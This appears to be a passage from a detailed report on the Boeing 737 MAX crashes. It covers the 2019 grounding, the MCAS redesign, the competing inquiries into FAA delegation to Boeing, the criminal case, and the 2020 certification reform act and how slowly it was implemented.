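By that date the second aircraft had crashed. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and regulators in Europe, Australia, Singapore and elsewhere followed within a day or so. The FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On the evening of 12 March it said that its review "shows no systemic performance issues" and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify a grounding.

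The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flight paths were similar. Boeing also reported that a part recovered from the wreckage in Ethiopia indicated the flaps had been up, the condition in which MCAS could operate. Bahrami recommended a grounding, and the FAA ordered it that afternoon. By then 51 other regulators had acted.

Those regulators had no better evidence than the FAA, but they reversed the burden of proof. Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and the regulators wanted a reason to believe the type was safe before it flew again. The FAA had more reason for caution than any of them, because it already knew that MCAS needed a redesign and had estimated what would happen without one.

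### The redesign and the return to service

Boeing's expected six weeks became almost two years. It changed MCAS in three main ways, which KNKT described while the work was still under way:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The difference was about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on the Ethiopian one.
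- **One activation.** MCAS moves the stabiliser once for each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and does not start again after the pilot trims.
- **Limited movement.** MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counteract it by pulling on the column.

The first change alone would have prevented the activations on all three flights. The other two protect the aircraft if the comparison fails, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every MAX.

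Training changed more slowly. In October 2019 Boeing was still preparing a computer course, and it did not recommend simulator sessions until January 2020. The FAA published its proposed requirements for public comment in August 2020 and lifted the grounding on 18 November. It required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. US airlines resumed flights in December. FAA staff, not Boeing's, issued the airworthiness certificates for new aircraft.

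Before the crashes, other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, although Brazil's regulator had listed MCAS among the differences that pilots should know about. After the crashes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own review and test flights of the redesigned aircraft before approving it in January 2021. Unlike the FAA, EASA let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, and for a time it barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. It also got Boeing to commit to developing a further source of angle-of-attack data.

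The stick shaker decision dealt with a real problem. According to KNKT, the Lion Air captain who landed safely had difficulty communicating over the noise. A second regulator had judged the distraction differently on the same evidence.

### What else the re-examination found

While the aircraft was on the ground, Boeing and the FAA dealt with a series of other faults, which the House Committee collected.

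| Fault | Possible effect or extent | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles of electrical wire too close together in about 12 places | Could disable the stabiliser's electric motor and lead to loss of control | Design |
| Two software faults in the flight control computers | Runaway stabiliser unrelated to MCAS; autopilot disengaging on final approach | Design |
| Flight control computers that failed to start with the new software | Appeared on a test aircraft after simulator tests had shown no problem | Fault in the update |
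| Rags, tools and other debris in fuel tanks and other interior spaces | About half of some 400 undelivered aircraft | Production |
| Damaged metal foil in engine panels | Could lead to loss of engine power or misleading displays | Production |
| Weakened tracks for the panels at the front of the wing | 178 MAX aircraft and 133 of the previous model | Production |
| Head-up displays with sensors that nobody had tested for compatibility | 173 MAX aircraft and 618 of the previous model | Production and approval |

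The production faults are weak evidence about whether Boeing could judge its own designs. Boeing, rather than outsiders, also found some of the problems on the list, including the debris and the start-up failure, which it found in its own testing.

The wiring is the best evidence for having a review that the manufacturer does not control. The aircraft had passed certification even though its wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules. Boeing asked to leave the wires where they were, and the FAA refused. The danger was remote and moving the wires in hundreds of finished aircraft was expensive, so a manufacturer's interests could easily affect its judgement.

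But the FAA's draft review of February 2019 was also independent of Boeing, and it accepted MCAS as compliant a month before the second crash. FAA staff checked the design against the same rules and left the same assumptions about pilots largely in place. The later review was more demanding partly because 346 people had died, the aircraft could not fly until the review was finished, and foreign regulators could reject the result. An outside review without those pressures might find far fewer problems.

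## 2019 to 2026: whether investigators blamed delegation

The two crashes led to at least seven official inquiries. None blamed delegation alone, and they disagreed about how much it mattered that Boeing employees had made findings on the FAA's behalf.

The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and cautioned against dismantling it. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had delegated too much and blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Two other inquiries took positions between these. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA oversees it adequately, but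 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to do so. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's final report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process.

### What each inquiry was asked to do and could see

| Inquiry | Task | Main evidence | Conclusion on causes |
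|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, September 2019 | Examine how Boeing had assessed the hazards of MCAS | Parts of Boeing's safety analysis; preliminary crash data | Real crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Check whether the flight controls met the rules | Briefings; two weeks with documents held by Boeing | The FAA could not judge MCAS independently |
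| KNKT, October 2019 | Explain the Lion Air crash | Flight recorders, maintenance records, Boeing documents | Nine contributing factors; delegation is not one of them |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | Review the certification process | Six months of interviews and briefings | The process was effective, but some assumptions about pilots were out of date |
| House Committee majority staff, September 2020 | Investigate the design, development and certification of the MAX | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews, whistleblowers | Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness; "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA |
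| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 and February 2021 | Audit the FAA's certification and oversight | FAA and Boeing records; interviews | Weak FAA guidance and poor communication; Boeing's unit was not independent enough |
| Ethiopian investigators, December 2022 | Explain the Ethiopian Airlines crash | Flight recorders | Repeated MCAS commands caused by a false reading |

These differences in task explain part of the disagreement. The Special Committee, a panel of five aviation and safety experts, described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". Its mandate was not to find fault, and people may have spoken to it more freely as a result. It did not evaluate the aircraft or the assumptions behind the safety assessments, so its approval of the process does not mean that the assessment of MCAS was sound.

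The House Committee had much better access to Boeing employees' messages to each other. Its report is the fullest account of what happened inside the company, although one party's staff wrote it and concentrated on failures.

The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported to Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, had once led the NTSB, and none of its FAA members had worked on the MAX. US export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations kept some information from the panel. Its members did not have to agree on the recommendations, so some may reflect the views of only a few members.

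In December 2020, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman, reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review.

### Two accounts of how the FAA delegated MCAS

The Special Committee noted that the FAA had kept responsibility for certifying the flight controls, including MCAS, for most of the project. The agency delegated this work to Boeing only after several years of design review, and the committee considered the delegation appropriate.

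The Inspector General's account is much less reassuring. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment said he recommended delegating the approval without knowing that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The FAA had by then spent years reviewing the flight controls.

The Inspector General also reported that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013 and all 91 by the end of the project in March 2017.

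Investigators differed on whether this delegation was normal. The Special Committee said the FAA typically delegated more plans as a large project progressed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the FAA did not seem to let other companies accept their own certification plans very often, though the review had not studied them exhaustively.

Whether the delegation was harmful depends on whether an FAA engineer in the unit member's place would have found the fault. That depends on which documents the engineer would have had and which rules they would have applied.

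### Delegation itself

An FAA engineer who worked only from the documents Boeing submitted would probably have missed the fault. The engineer who recommended delegating the approval had already done much of that work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and an early safety assessment still described MCAS as it was before Boeing extended it to low speeds. Boeing had adapted many of the documents from those for the 737 NG, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The panel concluded that the documents would not have shown FAA staff which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail.

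The FAA came to a similar view in a review it began in January 2019. It found that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment "would not have been able to fully understand how MCAS worked" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). FAA managers were still considering the review when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it.

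Boeing's unit members could see much more than the FAA. The reasoning behind the hazard ratings was in internal Boeing documents, and the FAA received only a summary. An FAA engineer with a unit member's access would have had a far better chance of catching the problem with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design.

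The panel argued in part that MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change the feel of the control column rather than to trim the aircraft. It thought that FAA staff who fully understood this would have demanded an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work out how the rules apply to an unresolved question. Writing one would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, leaving pilots unable to raise the nose by pulling on the column.

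This judgement was made after the crashes, when everyone knew where to look, but some evidence for it predates them. Boeing engineers, including at least one unit member, had already worried about the single sensor and repeated activation, and colleagues had discounted their concerns. So finding the problem did not require an FAA employee. The advantages of an FAA employee would have been pay that Boeing's managers did not decide and the power to refuse approval until someone answered those concerns.

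The Inspector General identified another conflict of interest. Some unit members assessed certification requirements for the FAA while also finalising design details for Boeing, according to Gates. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA examine this arrangement, and cited documented cases of Boeing managers pressing for a quick compliance finding without allowing enough time for a review.

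However, FAA engineers also faced pressure. The Inspector General found that those in the office overseeing Boeing worked in "an organizational culture driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". The FAA had also missed the gap in Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery when it reviewed that work itself. Senate Commerce Committee staff said that even after the MAX crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Keeping the work inside the FAA would have improved the odds of catching the fault, but it is hard to say by how much.

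### Information the FAA did not have

In 2016, after enlarging MCAS, Boeing revised its hazard assessment. It concluded that an unwanted activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. The Columbian reported that Boeing did not give the FAA this assessment or the analysis that had found that a combination of angle-of-attack failures could be catastrophic but was extremely unlikely.

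An FAA engineer with those documents would have had good reason to object. Because one faulty sensor could set off MCAS, the 10-second limit should have raised the question of whether a single failure could destroy the aircraft.

It is less clear that Boeing broke a rule by keeping these documents from the FAA. Boeing considered the failure analysis "an internal document only", and the FAA had not required it. The minutes of the June 2013 meeting about how to describe MCAS are better evidence that Boeing intended to mislead. The word "withheld" therefore covers both a deliberate effort to play down MCAS and documents the FAA had not asked for.

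The process also made it easy for Boeing to keep attention away from MCAS, because the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one. Steven Bradbury, the Department of Transportation's general counsel, wrote in response to the Inspector General that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers". Bradbury was defending the FAA, but his response also implies that the agency had no dependable way to notice when the information was incomplete.

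According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA received the hazard summary and the preliminary safety assessment only when it was about to authorise its own flight tests. By then it was much too late for the agency to influence the design of MCAS.

A regulator fully independent of Boeing could miss the fault for the same reason. Canada's aviation authority reviewed the FAA's approval before accepting the MAX. According to testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official later told a parliamentary committee that this review had not been a "rubber stamp" and that Boeing had not fully described MCAS to the FAA. The official had an interest in defending the review, but the example suggests that a second reviewer adds little protection if it depends on the same incomplete description.

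More information might not have been enough. FAA test pilots knew of the 2016 revision, but key certification engineers did not. To recognise the danger, someone had to know about the larger movement, the single sensor and the effect of a slow response. That person also needed the authority to act.

### Rules that assumed quick pilots

Manufacturers seemed to treat the FAA's delays for test pilots, one second to recognise a failure and three to react, as a prediction of how airline crews would behave, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. For MCAS, the calculation was

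4 seconds × 0.27 degrees a second = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily correct a movement of that size.

The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. In several later FAA studies, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found substantially longer times than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

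An FAA engineer who followed this guidance could have accepted Boeing's assumption even with access to all of Boeing's documents. This is the best argument that delegation was not the main problem. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures* (2019) reports that KNKT likewise found the assumptions about crews "consistent with current industry guidelines" and still wrong. The NTSB aimed its recommendations at the same weakness and warned that the FAA was still using the process for other aircraft.

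The rules for amended certificates had a different gap. They required Boeing to examine what it had changed and whatever those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and adding MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both categories even though they could affect MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine the unchanged parts on which a change depends. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the rule to deal with new technology on old designs, and the Inspector General's page for the audit lists that recommendation as open.

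These gaps do not fully excuse Boeing or the FAA, because a specialist could have challenged parts of the safety assessment under the existing guidance. One example concerns the "hazardous" rating that Boeing gave an MCAS failure during harder manoeuvres. A hazardous failure may occur about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing also took credit for the small chance, set at 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be flying in that range when MCAS failed. This relaxed the requirement on the system itself:

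(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 10,000

MCAS could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit for "hazardous". That is ten times as often as the "major" rating allowed in normal flight, so the more serious rating no longer had a practical effect on the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not standard industry practice. Boeing had taken the 1 in 1,000 figure from guidance that the panel believed was meant for choosing flight tests. Without the credit, a single sensor would have been too unreliable at KNKT's estimated failure rate.

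Boeing also had to show that pilots could control the aircraft after the stabiliser had run for three seconds. It used the ordinary electric trim speed of 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27. Boeing therefore tested an error of 0.6 degrees, when MCAS could have produced 0.81 in that time. The difference was small compared with the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could eventually move the stabiliser, but a careful reviewer might have asked why Boeing had not used the faster rate.

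The panel even doubted whether the MAX had met every rule. It suspected that MCAS and related functions might count as a system for warning pilots of a stall. FAA guidance did not accept such a system if a single failure could set it off. The panel did not settle the question and asked the FAA to review it. Its doubts make the common finding that Boeing and the FAA "followed the process" less reassuring, since they could have followed it and still made wrong judgements.

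### How much of the blame belongs to delegation

The wrong assumptions about pilots came first. They let Boeing rate the mild version of MCAS as "major" in 2012, and they would probably have misled an FAA engineer too. They became much more dangerous in 2016, when Boeing expanded MCAS and key FAA engineers did not find out. After that, Boeing employees were best placed to stop it, and those who had doubts did not take them to the FAA.

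KNKT defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Delegation probably meets that definition, though KNKT did not list it. But the FAA would probably still have approved the MAX without delegation if it had used the same guidance and incomplete documents. The House Committee was right that the conflict of interest was harmful, but removing delegation would not have fixed the assumptions, as the Special Committee said. The Special Committee's description of the system as "well controlled" is much harder to defend, because the FAA had delegated approval of a critical aircraft system without key engineers knowing what it did.

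### The criminal case

Prosecutors focused on the withholding of information and did not address delegation. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA specialists who set pilot training requirements. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the specialists about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

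The agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. This account is much narrower than that of the House Committee, which found serious failures among Boeing's managers. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a bad safety decision is not a crime unless prosecutors can prove intent.

Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only person charged. Prosecutors alleged that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS operated at low speeds and had hidden this from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him poorly informed and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict means prosecutors did not prove he committed fraud, but it does not contradict the finding that key FAA staff lacked the information.

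In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to how the government would choose an independent monitor for the company and to the court's limited role.

The department then decided not to prosecute. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing committed $1.1 billion to a fine, further compensation for families, and improvements to compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He disagreed that dropping it served the public interest but concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse. Victims' relatives asked a federal appeals court to revive the prosecution.

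## 2020 to 2024: what the reform law changed

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* as part of a year-end spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020, less than six weeks after the FAA let the MAX fly again. Many of the Act's provisions address specific faults in how Boeing and the FAA had handled MCAS. The Act was also a change of direction for Congress, which had previously encouraged the FAA to delegate certification to manufacturers' employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

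### What a manufacturer must disclose

Investigators had struggled to show that Boeing broke a rule by keeping its more worrying documents on MCAS from the FAA. The Act created such a rule by requiring any company that applies for a new or amended type certificate for an airliner to give the FAA "safety critical information", even about work the FAA has delegated.

| What the company must disclose | What this would have covered on the MAX |
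|---|---|
| The design, purpose and failure modes of any system that operates critical controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew | MCAS itself, including its reliance on one sensor |
| Any failure that the company expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic | Arguably the 2012 simulator result and the 10-second limit in the 2016 assessment |
| Any handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software | The light control column in a wind-up turn |
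| New information or design changes that materially alter an earlier disclosure | The 2016 extension of MCAS to low speeds |

The law might not have required Boeing to disclose the simulator result. Boeing could have argued that it had found an MCAS failure would be catastrophic only if the pilot reacted slowly. It would have had much less room to dispute a duty to disclose MCAS and the later changes to it.

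The FAA must also make sure flight manuals describe any such system and tell pilots what to do if it fails. This rule would have barred Boeing from leaving MCAS out of the manual.

For an amended certificate, the Act directs the FAA to require a single document at the start of a project listing all new systems and intended changes. Boeing had named MCAS in a similar paper in 2012 and it attracted little attention, so such a list is not enough by itself. The Act therefore also requires the FAA to check at several points in a project whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

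A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what Moody's estimated Boeing earned on a single MAX. A company that knowingly presents aircraft that do not match their approved design can be fined up to $1 million per aircraft. For the roughly 200 aircraft that Boeing delivered without a working sensor alert, the maximum would have been about $200 million. The fine for hiding a dangerous failure could therefore be much smaller than the fine for a missing alert. The greater threat to a company that breaks the disclosure rules is that the FAA can refuse or revoke the type certificate.

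The Act also requires the FAA to revoke a pilot's airline transport pilot certificate if the pilot, acting for the company, knowingly makes a false statement about these matters. Congress probably had Boeing's technical pilots in mind. The FAA would still have to show that the pilot knew the statement was false, and prosecutors later failed to convince a jury in the one criminal trial over MCAS.

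### Approval of unit members and contact with the FAA

Since 1 January 2022, each new unit member at a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or appliances has needed the FAA's approval. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the agency has 30 days to decide on each application. Candidates must meet minimum qualifications, which cover technical skill, knowledge of the rules and "good moral character". The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time, and it may not delegate the approvals to the company. In 2005 it had expected that experienced companies might one day choose members without its review, which the Act now rules out.

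Approval restores part of the older system, in which the FAA appointed each engineering representative. A unit member now holds a personal approval and could lose it for poor work. But the company still selects the candidates and decides whether to keep employing them.

The Act also restored direct contact between unit members and the FAA. Neither the agency nor the company may prohibit it, whereas Boeing's procedures had allowed it only on certain technical points. At makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must assign advisers to the unit members who make compliance findings. The advisers must stay in regular contact with these members and monitor their work.

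These provisions would have made it easier for the unit member who worried about MCAS in 2016 to call the FAA, but would not have required the member to do so. The Act places the duty to disclose on the company, so the FAA may still depend on an individual's willingness to bypass colleagues and contact the agency directly.

### The ban on interference

The Act made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. It defines interference in two ways:

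- "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence the unit member improperly
- other duties that conflict with the unit member's work for the FAA

The law defines bad behaviour narrowly. A countdown clock in a conference room or a test pilot dismissing a colleague's concern would almost certainly not qualify. The provision on conflicting duties may be more useful, because it does not require anyone to have intended harm. The Inspector General had found such conflicts among Boeing's unit members.

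The FAA issued its first policy on the ban on interference in September 2022, about 20 months after the Act became law. Its *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) treats undue pressure as a form of interference, including reprisals such as changing the pay or duties of someone who reports a problem. The policy covers every company in the ODA programme, although the ban in the Act covers only airliner manufacturers, as Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* pointed out.

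A complaint goes through the following steps:

1. The company tells the FAA about the complaint within two business days.
2. An administrator of the company's own ODA unit investigates and finishes within 30 days, unless the FAA grants an extension.
3. The company reports the result to the FAA within another 15 days.
4. The FAA team that oversees the company has 30 days to propose accepting or rejecting the result.
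5. A separate FAA review team has 30 days to agree or disagree, and the agency then has 15 days to answer the company.

If everyone uses the full time, the process takes

30 + 15 + 30 + 30 + 15 = 120 days

A certification decision could go ahead long before the FAA had ruled on whether someone improperly influenced it.

The company is also the first to investigate alleged interference. Unit members can complain directly to the FAA, but the agency may then ask the company to investigate. In September 2023, the FAA added its separate review team to check that the facts support findings of no interference. The company must also survey every unit member anonymously once a year about unreported interference, and the FAA reviews the answers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had learned of Boeing's 2016 survey only from a whistleblower.

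In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell cited 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA, a figure from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). That is few for a unit that had about 1,500 members in 2019, and it could mean that there was little pressure or that people were still afraid to report it. The allegations do show that some complaints now reach the FAA.

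The FAA kept the interference policy in temporary notices for three years. In October 2025, almost five years after the Act, it issued a revised handbook, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, the revision covers interference, direct contact with the FAA, the approval of unit members and the assignment of advisers.

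### Checking assumptions about pilots

The FAA had delegated the approval of MCAS without checking whether airline pilots would react as Boeing assumed. The Act restricts delegation for any "critical system design feature", meaning one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate compliance findings or the review of safety assessments for such a feature until it "has reviewed and validated any underlying assumptions related to human factors", meaning assumptions about how people notice problems and respond to them. Routine tasks are exempt from this restriction.

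The FAA must check assumptions about pilots only if a failure is severe enough, but the severity rating may depend on those same assumptions, so the limit on delegation is partly circular. MCAS would probably have qualified for the check, because Boeing rated its failure "hazardous" during harder manoeuvres. A similar system that a manufacturer rated "major" during all manoeuvres might not.

Another provision partly closes this gap. The Act directed the FAA to write regulations requiring a safety assessment of every significant design change under an amended certificate. The assessment must use "realistic pilot response times" and consider the effect on the whole aircraft. The company must update it after each further significant change and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions, which FAA staff must review. FAA guidance must also ensure "appropriate review" of any change whose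 failure would be rated "major" or worse. Had such rules applied when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, the FAA should have received a new assessment, provided the agency recognised the change as significant.

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments bans catastrophic single failures, but the ban has a similar limit. It helps only once the manufacturer or the FAA has recognised that a failure could be catastrophic.

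In a separate provision, Congress went further and barred the FAA from issuing a new or amended type certificate for an airliner unless the company shows that its assumptions about pilot response times are realistic and based on test data, analysis or another technical method. But the bar applies only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from an expert review, and the FAA decides which of the review's recommendations need regulations. The Act set no deadline for those regulations, which is a weak timetable for a provision that addresses the main wrong assumption about MCAS.

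The Inspector General also found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, Airliner Watch (2023) reported. The Act authorised $7.5 million a year for three years of human factors research. Boeing had relied on test pilots when it assessed MCAS, and the Act directed the FAA to require that manufacturers' operational evaluations include airline pilots with different levels of experience.

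The Act also addressed the commercial motive for minimal pilot training. Until the FAA sets the training requirements for a new airliner, the manufacturer may not promise a buyer a particular kind of training without a clear disclaimer, and may not offer rebates tied to training. The training discount in Boeing's contract with Southwest would now be illegal. Airlines still prefer aircraft that need less training, so manufacturers still have a reason to argue for less.

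### Changes inside the FAA

The law also bars the FAA from paying its employees bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, which addresses the Inspector General's criticism of a schedule-driven culture. FAA engineers and inspectors can now report safety concerns through a confidential system. For each new airliner project, the agency must set up a team of experts in flight controls, software, human factors and pilot training. The team recommends which findings the FAA should keep rather than delegate, and the agency must respond in writing. This should make it less likely that only some FAA offices learn of a change like the 2016 revision of MCAS.

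The law also requires the FAA to notify congressional committees of its assessment of the risk of further crashes after a fatal airliner accident that is likely to lead to an order to correct the design. In 2018 the FAA did not share its estimate of 15 more MAX crashes outside the agency.

The restrictions on moving between the FAA and industry are narrower. Manufacturers and airlines may not have a former FAA inspector or certification official represent them before the agency for two years if that person was responsible for overseeing them. FAA supervisors may not oversee a company that employed them in the past year. Neither rule would have stopped Ali Bahrami from moving from the FAA to a trade association and back, because trade associations do not hold manufacturing or airline certificates.

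### Whistleblowers and safety management systems

The Act protects employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers from dismissal or other punishment for telling their employer or the government about an actual or alleged violation of FAA rules or federal aviation safety law. This may not protect someone who thinks a design is dangerous but cannot name a rule it breaks. The engineers who questioned the single sensor and repeated activation were roughly in that position.

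A provision on safety management systems covers such concerns better. A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking that its controls work. The FAA had required airlines, but not manufacturers, to have one, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Under the Act, an aircraft manufacturer's system must let employees report hazards and concerns confidentially, whether or not they involve a violation, and the company must send the FAA a summary at least twice a year. The system must also collect feedback from airlines and pilots so that the company can check whether its design assumptions hold in service.

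This could catch a wrong assumption after an aircraft enters service, but only if someone survives to report the problem or the company learns from a crash quickly enough. It also relies on the manufacturer to summarise its own employees' warnings fairly.

### The expert panel

Congress ordered a panel of 24 people to review airliner manufacturers with ODA units, including Boeing, instead of leaving that job to the FAA alone. The panel was to assess the manufacturers' safety culture and their ability to make sound decisions on the FAA's behalf.

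The panel could enter a company's premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees if a majority of its members agreed. At least ten members had to endorse a finding, and at least 18 a recommendation. The FAA had to publish the report within five days, including any dissents. The panel had strong powers but was only partly independent of the agency and the industry. Five members were FAA employees, four came from other companies with ODA units, and only two served as independent engineering experts. Others represented NASA, airlines and unions.

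The panel could not order anyone to act, but if the FAA rejected a recommendation, it had to explain why publicly within six months. In its statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### What came late

The Act contained many short deadlines, and the FAA missed several important ones.

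| Requirement | Date set by the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Convene the expert panel, which then had 270 days to report | 26 January 2021 | The panel reported in February 2024 |
| Issue regulations on system safety assessments | 27 December 2022 | The FAA's rule took effect in September 2024 |
| Issue the rule on safety management systems | About January 2023 | The FAA issued it in April 2024 |
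| Finish revising the process for amended type certificates | 27 December 2023 | The Inspector General's recommendation on new technology in old designs is still listed as open |

If the FAA had convened the panel on time, the panel's report would have been due by about October 2021, more than two years before it appeared. The delay on amended certificates may matter more. Congress asked the FAA to decide how far features such as a new flight control system, or software needed to make the aircraft stable, should rule out an amended certificate. It also asked whether an approved design should eventually become too old to amend. Both questions bear directly on the decision to fit new engines and MCAS to a 1960s design.

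The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the Inspector General's 2021 report and said it would complete them by 2025, according to Airfreight News' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. HSToday reported that the FAA kept the compliance findings for the MAX redesign instead of delegating them to Boeing, but was still writing some of the lessons into its procedures when the Inspector General reviewed that work. The same review found that guidance on assessing risk after an accident had not changed for more than a decade, according to Airliner Watch.

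In May 2022 the FAA's Boeing office extended Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five. The office wanted to see whether Boeing would reduce interference with the ODA unit, make the unit more independent and correct known problems on time. The shorter term gave the FAA an earlier chance to impose conditions, although it could already suspend the ODA at any time.

In 2024 Congress extended several provisions of the Act, including funding for approving unit members, which now runs to 2028. The new law also requires ethics training for unit members and sets up a forum, held every two years, where companies can share good practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization*.

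### The crew-alerting deadline

The Act's requirement for modern cockpit alerts was one of the few that could stop Boeing from selling an aircraft, and Congress changed it days before it took effect. From 27 December 2022, it would have barred the FAA from issuing a type certificate for an airliner unless the alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritize them. The MAX lacked such a system because the FAA had granted Boeing an exception, partly because of cost.

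The ban did not apply to MAX models that the FAA had already approved, but the 737-7 and the longer 737-10 were still waiting for approval. Without a waiver, Boeing would have had to redesign their cockpits or give up on selling them. In July 2022 its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said publicly that the company might cancel the 737-10. There was also a safety argument for a waiver, because pilots who moved between MAX models would otherwise have had to learn two alerting systems, though this would also be a reason to keep the old system on every future 737.

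In December 2022 Congress limited the ban to aircraft whose manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020. This exempted both models, however long their certification took. The 737-10 was still waiting for approval in June 2026, about three and a half years after the original cut-off, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). Boeing could not have counted on that much time, but the delay weakens the argument that a redesign would have been impossible.

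Congress asked for something in return. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two additions that every MAX must eventually have, or their equivalents. One is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, and the other is a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Two deadlines run from the date on which the FAA approves the 737-10:

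- After one year, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new MAX whose design lacks them.
- After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

The enhanced system checks whether each sensor gives the readings expected at particular moments. Boeing explains that a sensor should briefly show a high angle when the aircraft lifts off, then move close to zero as it gains speed. If a sensor fails one of five such checks, the software blocks or replaces its data and shows the pilots which side has failed. A separate switch lets pilots silence the stick shaker. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and reported that the checks would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is good evidence that the checks catch the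 kinds of failure seen so far, but weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds.

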